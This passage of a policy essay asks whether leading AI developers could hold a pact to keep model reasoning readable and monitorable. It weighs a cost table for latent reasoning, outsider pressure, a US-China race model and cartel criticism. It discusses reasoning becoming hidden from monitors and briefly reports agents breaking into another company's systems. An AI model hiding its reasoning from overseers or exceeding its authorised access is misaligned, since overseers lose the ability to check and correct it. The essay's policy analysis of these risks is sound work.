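An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the efficiency of latent reasoning. Suppose the effective computing power behind the best models, counting both hardware and better methods, grows tenfold each year. The leaders then have 10^(7/12), or about 3.8, times the effective computing power of a developer seven months behind. If that developer adopted latent reasoning while the leaders stayed with readable text, its position would change as follows.

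| Efficiency gain from latent reasoning | Equivalent progress | Position of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Just under 2 months | About 5 months behind |
| 3 times | Just under 6 months | About 1 month behind |
| 10 times | 12 months | About 5 months ahead |

A gain of 1.4 times is close to the modest estimate for one recent looped model. Delaney guessed that developers would stop keeping reasoning readable at a gain of roughly three times, and the median guess of the researchers his team asked was ten times. A pact among the leaders is fairly safe from outsiders at the low end of this range, but at the high end it would last only until an outsider made the technique work. The calculation assumes that the outsider has the hardware and skill to use the technique at full scale, which export controls on chips may prevent, and it ignores everything else the leaders might improve in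 the meantime.

There are good reasons to think a pact could hold for some years. The leading developers would still protect people from the most capable unmonitored models, even if weaker models became unreadable. Developers outside the pact also benefit from readable reasoning because it helps them debug their models. And a conditional clause could let the leading developers respond if a rival outside the pact caught up.

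The main reason for doubt is that an outsider could put pressure on the leading developers well before it reached the frontier. It may only need to offer a model that is nearly as good and much cheaper. Customers would notice the lower price but probably not the difference in monitorability. The leading developers' investors would then ask why those companies were still paying for something their competitors had dropped.

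Some of the leading developers might not join either. A pact between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would cover the three developers that have published the most about monitorability. It would leave out Meta and xAI, which have also signed the White House Accord and have more computing power than almost any other developer outside the pact. thezvi singles out those two when he explains how a company might game a risk report. If he is right about them, the company most likely to undermine the pact is an American one that has signed a voluntary document, and Congress could bind it far more easily than it could bind a Chinese company.

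A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute suggests what would have to change for China to slow down. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes the preprint's model of a race between two players, which depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, both players want to pause but each fears that the other will exploit a pause. In another, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when its chip supply falls.

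This would favour telling Chinese developers what the leaders have learned about the risk, including methods for measuring monitorability and evidence from incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. The White House has set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, which could carry some of this information. The model is simple, and a shortage of chips would surely make it harder to sprint in practice. But restricting a rival and persuading it to cooperate are different aims, and one can get in the way of the other.

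In his first essay, Amodei wanted both to slow AI down and to widen the American lead. The Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* called his proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A bound on monitorability would be easier to separate from the contest between the US and China than a limit on the pace of progress, because a Chinese laboratory could adopt the same tests without accepting permanent second place. It would have more reason to do so if the tests were public and its researchers had helped to write them.

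### Do joint standards protect incumbents?

Critics in Europe and the United States have described the pacing proposals as a cartel. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that they follow a familiar strategy of raising rivals' costs, in which a company voluntarily takes on a burden and then asks the state to impose it on competitors who find it harder to bear. The article borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to two groups that supported bans on selling alcohol, one for profit and one on principle. It says that here the bootlegger and the Baptist are the same person. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies and might threaten open-source models, which it considers perhaps the greatest long-term challenge to closed developers.

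The charge is partly right for monitorability. Precise tests and resident evaluators have fixed costs that are negligible for a large company. A cap on depth could do more damage, because looping is most valuable to companies that can't afford large models. If the leading companies banned looping for everyone, their competitors would lose one of the cheaper ways to catch up.

But the leaders might lose more than anyone from a ban on latent reasoning, because they have the money and researchers to exploit it at the largest scale. They would also have to show outsiders their models' raw reasoning and facts about their designs, even though secrecy is one of their main protections against imitators. And the fear that unmonitored agents will do serious damage is more than a pretext for keeping competitors out, since OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems.

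A bound that applied only to near-frontier models would exempt a three-billion-parameter looped model, and a start-up would have to pay for testing only once it had a near-frontier model, when it would probably have the money. Public tests, membership open to any developer that meets the terms, and a say for customers and independent researchers would make it harder for leading developers to tailor the rules to their own products. The same features would help defend the agreement in an antitrust case, so developers who want a bound for honest reasons have little to lose by accepting them.
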